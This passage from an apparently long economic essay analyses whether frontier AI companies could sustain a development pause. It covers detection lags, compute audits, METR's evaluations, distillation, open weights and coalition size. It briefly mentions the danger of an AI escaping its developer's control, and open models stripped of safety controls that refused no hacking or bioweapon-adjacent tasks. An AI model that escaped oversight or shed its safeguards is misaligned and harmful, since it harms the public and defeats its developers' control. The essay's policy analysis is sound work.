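| 1 | 12% | 11% | Only an endless race is stable |
| 3 | 24% | 6.8% | An endless race is no longer stable |

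Faster monitoring can make a joint stop harder to sustain. The stop fails once the news rate passes about 0.43, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop. Cooperation returns at a rate of about 1.79, when a firm becomes willing to go first.

These two requirements separate the three zones of trust described earlier. When trust meets neither, endless racing is the only outcome. When it is enough only for a joint stop, the firms may either stop or race forever. When it is enough that a firm is willing to stop first, the risk of endless racing is limited. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this last zone, the chance that two willing firms still race forever is at most the square of the ratio of required to actual odds. At a news rate of 3 and actual odds of 0.09, that limit is 66 percent, so cooperation is only partly restored. Even instant news would lower the limit only to 30 percent.

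This result has limited relevance to a real pause because it depends on extreme distrust and permanent stops. If the 8.3 percent chance were accurate, both firms would be willing to stop less than 1 percent of the time, and the race would almost always continue whatever the monitoring. In this example, faster news backfires only when each firm sees a chance of between about 7 and 12 percent that its rival is willing. If each sees an even chance, a news rate of 1 limits the chance of an endless race between willing firms to about 1.5 percent. A company that can restart is also less tempted to wait, because it risks much less by going first. In the earlier example, the company that tried a month of pacing lost 0.8 percent.

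### Reporting conduct without reporting capability

News that a rival has stopped or resumed development is different from news about how capable its AI systems are. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues described earlier, news about capabilities made close rivals more reckless.

The leading AI companies are closely matched, so detailed news about capability could do harm if they believe a short lead will decide the contest. It would do less harm if they expect the lead to keep changing hands. A monitor could avoid much of this problem by reporting only whether a company has kept to the pause. Rivals need that information to carry out their threat, but they don't need to know exactly how far ahead or behind they are.

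### What outsiders can check in 2026

Computing power is the most obvious thing to watch, because capability research needs a lot of it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its AI chips run, classify the jobs, and publish the share that goes to capability research. In the paper's illustration, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent, and serving customers then takes 51 percent. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

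If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, hiding it is tolerable when the limit is 20 percent but serious when the limit is close to zero. In Li Gan's model of a takeoff, companies that put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research completed the takeoff in 29 months, while companies under the common rule, which allowed less than a tenth of a percent, took 69 months. A company that hid 6 percent during a near-total pause could therefore move much faster than its rivals.

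Individual training runs are harder to spot than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If one chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A monitor that looked only for the much larger runs outsiders expected would miss a run of this size.

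The disclosure worried some supporters of international verification. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking computing power, which assume that nobody can build dangerous systems outside the large clusters that inspectors watch. Another LessWrong user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. The worry is also greater for a treaty that must cover every data center in the world than for a pause among a few companies that open their own logs.

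Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because researchers can test many ideas in small experiments. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. A company could comply with a ban on large training runs, collect improvements for a year, and use them all as soon as the pause ended. Its rivals could do the same, which would limit its advantage but weaken the pause.

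Companies could also agree on a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after its first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Because loss is measured after the first stage, it doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore keep its loss constant and still make its models more capable. Tests of finished models avoid this problem, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

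Employees can see more than any outsider, though their estimates of speed aren't very reliable. For a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed its staff on their use of its models. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the results gave little evidence about the overall risk, citing the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. But an employee who sees a forbidden training run doesn't have to estimate anything. By Fudenberg and Koh's count, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July statement in favor of tools for pacing, so a company planning a secret breach would probably have to hide it from some of its own staff.

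### What evaluators saw and what Anthropic redacted

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress before they release a model, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. METR's work in 2026 is the best available evidence of what this can achieve.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So four rivals will accept the same inspector, at least for a review of the danger from their AI agents.

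The next assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is much closer to what a rival would want to know during a pause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

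METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it reflects a lasting problem. Rivals can use evidence about a company's progress to check whether it is cheating, but the same evidence may help them catch up. They will probably have to accept an evaluator's verdict without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

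The verdict may also be imprecise. A company that races after promising to pace at half speed is going twice as fast as it should, the same ratio METR was trying to measure. METR's main estimate from test scores was a speedup of 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator with similar evidence might recognize a doubling of speed but could easily miss a breach half that size. A full pause is easier to judge because one large training run is enough to prove a breach.

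A company's own public statements are a weaker substitute. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a fuller risk report, which METR read in confidence, put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public learned of that doubt on November 5, almost four months later.

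Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Permanent access would shorten the reporting lag more than another occasional report would. A pause would require the same access at every participating company, and evaluators would have to be able to alert the other companies without first getting permission from the one they were accusing.

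### Which lags are achievable

METR's record gives a rough idea of how fast evaluators can work. Its first report came out about nine weeks after the period it covered, and its second took eleven weeks of work and another week to publish. Both companies and evaluators could do better if they set out to detect a breach. These are judgments based on that record and on the limits of each kind of evidence:

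| Secret activity | Best means of detection | Plausible lag |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Evaluators with live access to computing logs | Days to weeks |
| A moderate shift of computing power to capability research | Regular audits of those logs | Two to four months |
| Better algorithms from small experiments | Interviews and trends in test scores | A year or more, if ever |

On the decade reading, detection lags of a few months hardly matter. With instant detection, pacing is stable at hazards above 5 percent a year. A four-month lag raises that minimum to about 5.4 percent, and a one-year lag raises it to about 6.1 percent. If these numbers were realistic, the evaluators' 2026 methods would already be fast enough for most purposes, and the level of danger would matter far more than the speed of detection.

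But reading one time unit as a decade assumes that racing raises a company's profit by only 20 percent a year. If the unit is two years instead, racing raises profit by 100 percent a year, and rivalry, impatience and danger grow in proportion. Every tolerable lag then falls to a fifth. The minimum hazard is 25 percent a year with instant detection and about 34 percent with a four-month lag. A pause would become harder to monitor as AI sped up research, because the same delay would hide more progress.

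Even short delays in detecting a breach would be dangerous if a small lead could largely decide who wins. In the earlier logit contest, with a prize worth 100, a three-month lead was worth 6 to a cheat when each month of lead had little effect on who won, and 50 when each month was almost decisive. Rivals also need time to respond after they learn of a breach. A paused company may have moved its chips to serving customers and its researchers to safety work, and each week spent moving them back has the same effect as another week of undetected cheating.

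Faster detection could also mean more mistakes. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models the news is always true, whereas real evaluators interpret ambiguous data. Suppose an audit has a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly accusing an honest company. Over two years, the chance of at least one false accusation is 38 percent for one company and 62 percent for two. Under a grim trigger, a single false accusation would end the pause for good. The temporary punishment described earlier, in which a rival matches the suspected advance and then pauses again, would do less damage while the evaluators checked the accusation.

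## Spillovers of capability, safety knowledge and danger

In the models of monitoring above, a company that secretly breaks a pause keeps everything it learns to itself, and its rivals can catch up only through their own work. In reality, rivals can also copy, because researchers change jobs, companies publish papers and models, and a competitor can train its model on a better model's answers. Economists call any effect of one firm's work on its rivals a spillover. Capability and knowledge of how to make AI safe both spill over between AI companies, and so does danger, because a disaster at one company could ruin the rest.

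### Research that leaks

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1984 that leaks of knowledge weaken the reward for private research but also let an industry reach a given level of technology at lower cost. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that choose how much research to do and then compete in the same market. Each firm's research lowers its own production costs, and a fraction s of that research also lowers its rival's costs for free.

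One more unit of research raises a firm's own output in proportion to 2 − s and changes its rival's output in proportion to 2s − 1. So a rival's research hurts a firm if less than half of it leaks, and helps if more than half does. This table applies the paper's formulas to one set of costs, with a competing firm's research set at 100 when nothing leaks:

| Share of research that leaks | Research if each firm decides alone | Research if the two decide jointly |
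|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 44 |
| 50% | 78 | 78 |
| 100% | 50 | 140 |

When nothing leaks, each firm does more than twice as much research as would be best for the two jointly, because part of its gain is business taken from the other. Both would therefore welcome a slowdown even if research were harmless. When everything leaks, each firm relies on its rival to do the research, and an agreement would speed research up. In theory, a competing firm's research falls by exactly half from the top row to the bottom row, whatever the costs. The empirical evidence is mixed on whether leaks reduce research spending.

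Copying also undoes a breach of a pause after the fact. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden work, the cheat kept its lead for as long as the resulting race lasted, and at a hazard of 7 percent a year the pause could survive a detection lag of about two years. Suppose instead that the rival can copy the cheat's new model as soon as it appears, and that the two then race from the same level. Cheating with a lag of L, measured in units of ten years, is worth

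0.455(1 − e^(−2.2L)) + 0.370e^(−2.7L)

compared with 0.400 for keeping to the pause. The longest tolerable lag rises to about 0.5 units, or five years. If the rival can copy only half of the lead, it is a little over three years.

Copying among members therefore makes a pause easier to keep, up to a point. If so much leaked that a company gained more than it lost from a rival's progress, the threat of renewed racing would no longer deter members from breaking the pause.

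### If every company published everything

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan considers the limiting case of leakage, in which every company publishes each capability finding immediately and all of them work from one shared frontier. This removes the contest between them, because research by any company brings everyone's arrival forward equally. With three companies, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize however hard it works.

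Publication also changes how much danger a company takes into account. As before, V is the danger avoided when all three companies take a month longer, and r is the monthly discount rate.

- **Separate frontiers, no contest.** A company that speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner gains r. Only one frontier in three has moved, so the danger rises by V/3. The company stops speeding up when V reaches 3r.
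- **One shared frontier.** The same research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third of a month. A full month takes three times the research and adds all of V, in return for the same r. The company stops when V reaches r.

A common rule that binds every company also stops at V = r, so publication alone brings the companies to the coordinated pace. Gan gives these shares of computing power for capability research:

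| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Racing | Contest removed | Everything published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| 25% | 50% | 5.2% | 0.72% |

Companies match the coordinated pace only if research is free and affects them only through danger and timing. If they had to pay for it, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, each would leave some of the research to the others, and they would go even slower.

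A bigger weakness is that publishing isn't self-enforcing. A company that holds back a finding gets a head start, so the incentive that tempts companies to break a pause also tempts them to keep secrets. Monitors would find these secrets as hard to detect as better algorithms. Delay has a similar effect, because if companies publish three months late, each can hold a lead of up to three months. The value of that lead depends, as before, on how decisive a lead is.

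Published findings also reach companies that never agreed to slow down, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. The members of the agreement could instead share findings only with one another, but they would have to prevent leaks. In an erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that spillovers are larger among the members of a research agreement than between members and outsiders, and larger for basic research than for the development of specific products.

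### How fast capabilities spread

Open-weight models trail the leading models by a few months on average, but the lag varies considerably between releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open release and the first public proprietary model with the same score on a common index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Among the latest releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December. The true gaps may be longer because the comparison excludes unreleased models. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

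A short lag doesn't prove copying, because companies may have the same ideas at about the same time. But there is direct evidence of distillation, a kind of copying in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation can require very little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

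Companies have also distilled on a far larger scale, if their American rivals are right. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also says that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The think tank SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* adds later accusations against Alibaba, bringing the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges, but cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently checked the counts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments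 of text, from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Other leaks are harder to count. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Researchers also legally carry know-how to new employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

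The classic theory predicts that all this should weaken the leaders' reward for research, and it is partly right about the mechanism. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a competitor that saves on data by distilling and can therefore undercut the original developer, although customers may get better models as a result. SemiAnalysis describes a fear that capable open models would ruin the leading companies' profit margins. But the leaders don't seem to have slowed down. In the same autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

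### Whether copiers can pass a paused frontier

Distillation could help outsiders catch up with a paused group of companies without helping them much to overtake it. The paused companies would keep selling their existing models, so outsiders could keep learning from those, but they would have no newer models to copy. If copying explains most of the followers' progress, a pause by the leaders would soon slow the followers too. If the followers depend mainly on their own engineering, those two to six months behind might pass the paused frontier within that time.

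A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily would leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

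By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the American lead over China shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. SCSP points out that such figures can't separate copied gains from original ones. Both probably contribute, which makes a pause of a few months much safer against outsiders than one of several years.

Defenses against distillation have mixed effects on a pause. Anthropic is developing ways to detect distillation and to make its models' outputs less useful for it. These defenses should slow outsiders and protect the members' lead. But they would also protect a member that broke the pause, because the other members couldn't copy its new model as easily.

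### The case against open release

Spreading capability also spreads the means to do harm. Developers of closed models can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who make them, but anyone can modify an open-weight model to remove its safety controls (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was only a few months behind the leading models. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic argues that distilled copies of a model are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

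Gan's result doesn't resolve this objection, because the danger in that model is that an AI escapes its developer's control, and that danger doesn't depend on how many people can use the AI. If misuse is the main worry, universal publication could slow the companies while making the world more dangerous.

Defenders of openness think the benefits are worth it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose crop disease on a phone with no signal. Those uses need models that people can download and keep, but not the most capable ones. The slowdown in Gan's model requires frontier companies to share research findings with one another, which they could do without releasing any weights.

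### Safety knowledge

A pause is worth much more if companies learn how to make AI safer while it lasts. In Gan's model, if safety research produced nothing, neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development, because delay would only prolong the use of dangerous systems.

Safety research reduces danger more when companies share the results. Suppose three companies are each responsible for a third of the danger, and a safety project would lower the total by 3 percentage points if all three used the results, but by only 1 point if one did. A company that already has the results then gains by giving them away, as long as they don't also help its rivals build better products. Much alignment research may help rivals in this way if, as the essay on pauses quoted earlier argued, it is nearly inseparable from capability research.

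Paying for the project is harder. If it costs 5 percent of a company's value, the three companies together would gain 9 and spend 5. But the company that pays would spend 5 and gain only 3, so each waits for another to do it. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in safety because much of the benefit goes to others. A pause could include an agreement to split the cost, which would leave each company paying about 1.7 for a gain of 3.

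Companies share information when they face a common threat and the information has little commercial value. For example, Anthropic shares the technical signs of distillation campaigns with other AI companies. But a company loses much less by sharing this kind of security intelligence than by sharing a research result.

Better safety research has a drawback if companies are still racing. Gan raises the productivity of safety research and lets the companies choose their speed again:

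| Productivity of safety research | Risk if speed stays the same | Computing power racing companies then put into capability research | Risk at that speed | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

Better safety research leaves less danger for another month of delay to remove, so the companies speed up. Their speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk, so the research still lowers the risk considerably.

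The companies also race faster than in the baseline when safety research is less effective. At three quarters of its baseline effectiveness, they again go at maximum speed and the risk reaches 89 percent, because delay adds too little safety to be worthwhile.

When safety research is 1.25 times as productive, companies under a common rule would also speed up development, raising its share of their computing power from 0.06 percent to 0.22 percent. Members of a pause would therefore want its limits to loosen as safety improved, and fixed limits would strain the agreement even if nobody had cheated.

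### A disaster that hits everyone

The risk of a shared disaster makes one company's restraint valuable to the others, which gives the companies something to bargain with. Suppose two companies are each worth 100. If only one races, it takes business worth 12 from the other. If both race, neither gains any. Each company that races adds a 10 percent chance of disaster. The table compares a disaster that ruins only the company that caused it with one that ruins both. In the first case, it ignores any business the survivor would pick up.

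| A company's expected value | Disaster ruins one company | Disaster ruins both |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 100 | 100 |
| Race alone | 100.8 | 100.8 |
| Both race | 90 | 81 |
| Pause alone | 88 | 79.2 |

Racing alone adds 0.8 to a company's payoff whether disasters are private or shared. But a return to racing lowers each company's payoff by 10 if disasters are private and by 19 if they are shared, so the threat of it is almost twice as severe when they are shared. Askell and colleagues list high shared losses among five factors that help companies cooperate. The others are trust, large gains from cooperating, little to lose if a rival doesn't reciprocate, and little to gain from exploiting a rival that does.

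The same example shows why shared danger isn't enough to make companies pause. If a disaster would ruin both companies, the one that races alone adds a 10 percent chance of destroying businesses worth 200, an expected loss of 20. It counts only its own share of that loss, 11.2, which is less than the 12 it takes from its rival, so it races. If it had to count all 20, it would pause. With more companies, each would count a smaller share of the harm it adds.

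Accidents that fall short of a catastrophe may also hurt every company, because governments tend to respond with rules for the whole industry. The prospect of such rules is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because a rule that delays everyone leaves each company's position in the race unchanged. In Gan's model, such a delay hurts a company less than a tenth as much as slowing down alone. Companies that privately want to slow down might even welcome the rule. An outright ban would hurt companies more. In the summer of 2026, policymakers in Washington considered a ban on open-weight models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A general ban would have taken products away from careful and careless developers alike.

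## The number of competitors, and those who stay outside

Most of the models so far have had two companies. A real pause would need more, and some developers, especially in China, might never join. Both factors affect how much a company gains by breaking the agreement and how much it would lose if its rivals retaliated.

### Why a larger group is harder to hold together

Price-fixing agreements also have to survive without a court to enforce them, so economists have studied how many firms can sustain one. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, consider n firms that sell the same product at the same cost. While they cooperate, each earns 1/n of the industry's profit in every round. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. Cooperation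 is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 1, so cooperation holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Equal companies | Discount factor required | Highest discount rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |

An extra member hurts twice. Each company's share of the benefits shrinks, and a cheat has more rivals to take business from.

The formula assumes that everyone sees a breach after one round, that the cheat takes all the income until then, and that no outsider enters the market. An AI company that broke a pause probably wouldn't take all of its rivals' income within a few months, which makes a pause easier to sustain than the table suggests. But a renewed race wouldn't eliminate everyone's profits, which makes a pause harder to sustain.

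The length of a round matters more than either of these. Suppose rivals notice a breach after three months. A company that discounts at 20 percent a year then has a δ of about 0.96 per round, and as many as 22 equal companies could cooperate, so ordinary impatience is not much of an obstacle. But if there is also a 20 percent chance each quarter that someone wins the contest for good, δ falls to 0.76 and the limit falls to four companies.

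A pause is harder to sustain when the companies are unequal. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a company with a share s of the profit needs a δ of at least 1 − s to keep cooperating, because a small company has more to gain by taking the market and less to lose in a price war. Five equal companies each need a δ of at least 0.80, but if the smallest has only 10 percent of the profit, it needs at least 0.90. This assumes that a small company could take the whole market by cheating, which is plausible in AI only if its new model would be clearly better than everyone else's.

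Larger groups also require more trust. In the stag hunt at the start, a company was willing to pause if it thought its one rival was at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If it has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the pause, and it treats their decisions as independent, it has to think each is at least about 84 percent likely to pause. False accusations also become more likely. At the error rate in the earlier audit example, the chance of at least one over two years rises from 62 percent for two companies to 91 percent for five.

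### When more rivals don't mean more racing

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan varies the number of companies in a takeoff. The hurdle is again the reduction in danger that a racing company requires before it accepts another month of delay. Gan first assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so each company causes a smaller share when there are more companies. The last column of the table uses Gan's formula for the opposite assumption, that each company adds the same amount of danger however many others there are.

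| Companies | Hurdle, total danger fixed | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle, danger per company fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% a month | 11% | 53% | 7.5% a month |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% | 7.5% |

Under the first assumption, a fourth company makes the other three count less of the danger they cause and gives each of them another rival to beat, so the hurdle rises with every entrant. Under the second, a company counts the same danger regardless of the industry's size, so an extra rival changes only the contest. Each company then has more to win, but the prize is a smaller part of what the industry is worth, because every company has its own business whether or not it wins.

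Adding rivals does not always make companies race harder. With a prize worth three times a company's own business, the contest's effect peaks at three companies. The effect would peak at four companies if the prize were worth eight times that business, and at five if it were worth 15 times. If losers got nothing, there would be no peak.

The second assumption seems more realistic if the main worry is that a company's own AI will escape its control, since adding a fifth developer doesn't make the other four's systems safer. But it gives little reason to welcome new developers, because in Gan's calculations for one to five companies, the total danger still rises with each addition. The new company adds more danger than any slowing by the others removes.

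Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result by assuming that firms share a fixed pool of resources. In Gan's model each new company brings its own computing power, whereas in theirs a new firm adds nothing to the industry's total. When another firm enters, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed and a smaller fraction into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

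In this model, more resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough to invest in both speed and safety. Cutting firms' resources therefore isn't necessarily the remedy. Dziuda, quoted by the university's policy school (UChicago Harris 2026), favors combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. A new competitor's priorities can also matter more than the number of competitors, since the researchers find that a government project that put safety first could make private firms more cautious.

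### If everyone can see everyone else stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms never pass the ceiling, because either can end the race there by visibly stopping. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh extend the argument to any number of firms. If three firms are at the ceiling, one that stops knows it leaves two, who will not pass it. The same reasoning then applies to four firms, and so on up to the whole industry.

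But the ceiling itself rises with the number of firms. In the earlier contest between two level firms, the proportional gain from progress was b + c/2. If n level firms divide the market by the same formula, the gain is b + c(1 − 1/n), which grows with n because each firm has more rivals to take business from. With the earlier numbers, the ceiling is 3.47 for two firms, 3.94 for three and 4.34 for six. The chance of disaster by the time they reach it is 78 percent for two firms, 85 percent for three and 90 percent for six.

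The argument also requires companies to observe each other closely. With six companies, each has to monitor the other five, which makes 30 monitoring links. Each must also believe that the others can see just as well, since a stop works only by prompting the next one. If the companies stopped one after another and each stop took a month to detect, the first to stop could wait five months for the last. A single company that never intends to stop breaks the chain, because the others can no longer count on being followed. A shared inspector who reported to all the companies at once would be much more useful than pairs of companies watching each other.

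### Agreements that only some companies join

A pause doesn't have to include everyone. By the standard definition, a partial agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and three other economists gave this definition in a 1983 study of cartels that set prices alongside independent firms. Stability is difficult because outsiders share the benefits. A firm outside a price cartel sells at the high price without having to cut its output, and a company outside a pause enjoys the lower risk of disaster without having to slow down.

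A small example shows how far this can limit membership. Six companies each choose a speed x. A company earns 30 from its existing products and 6x − x²/2 from new ones, and loses 1 for every unit of speed in the whole industry, its own included, because of the shared danger. A company acting alone would choose a speed of 5. Members of an agreement choose the speed that is best for all members together, so they go slower as more companies join, and stop if all six do.

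| Members | Members' speed | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 19.5 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 25.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | – |

Each of the six companies would earn 30 if they all paused, against 17.5 in a race. But a company that left the full agreement would earn 37.5 while the other five kept going slowly. The largest stable agreement has three members. A member would earn 19.5 whether it stayed or left, and an outsider's earnings would fall from 23.5 to 22 if it joined.

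The result changes if the remaining members respond to a departure by racing. A company that left the full pause would then soon earn 17.5 instead of 30, and all six would stay if they were patient enough. The threat to race is formally credible, because racing is an equilibrium once everyone expects it. But the five remaining companies could earn 25.5 each by continuing the pause without the deserter, and only 17.5 by racing. They would therefore have a strong reason to meet and call off the race, and a company thinking of leaving might count on that.

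Gan considers the smallest possible agreement, in which only one of three racing companies slows down. If it cuts its research to the level the common rule would set for all three, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A milder cut, to 10 percent research, lowers the chance to 68 percent, which is 30 percent of the reduction that limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

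The two rivals slow down because each now has a better chance of winning, and therefore more to lose in a disaster. But better odds can also make speed more rewarding, because each month gained then raises a company's chances by more. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a company's own business, where N is the number of companies. This is always true with two companies, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times a company's own business, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, one company's restraint makes the others go faster.

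UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms slow down when a rival credibly commits to caution. In both models, unilateral restraint has some value, but it does not replace an agreement that covers most of the frontier.

### Whether the company behind should stop first

A company in second place may take more risks because it is losing, or fewer because it has given up. In their preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) work out when each happens. In their model, two states race to deploy a dangerous technology and learn more about it over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

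The laggard cuts corners on safety if it badly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely. If it can tolerate losing, or if its technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits, and a close race is more dangerous. For three competitors, Stafford and colleagues find that one leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low, while a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the cruder technology works well. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

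This qualifies the usual view that close races are the most dangerous. Companies that can accept second place may be safer when one has a clear lead. But between hostile states, a pause that lets the lagging state catch up might make it less likely to gamble, provided it was already close enough to do so.

Some people argue that a laggard that is certain to lose should pause before the leader does. It would lose either way, but stopping removes the leader's reason to hurry and gives the leader time to be careful. The leader can then pause too, because it can restart whenever the laggard does and still win.

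The argument needs several conditions:

- The laggard can't catch up by racing, and the leader won't slow down enough for it to overtake.
- Coming second brings no extra reward for having kept up the chase.
- The laggard prefers the leader's victory to a disaster.
- The leader can see that the laggard has stopped, would notice if it restarted, and doesn't expect a new method to let it leap ahead.

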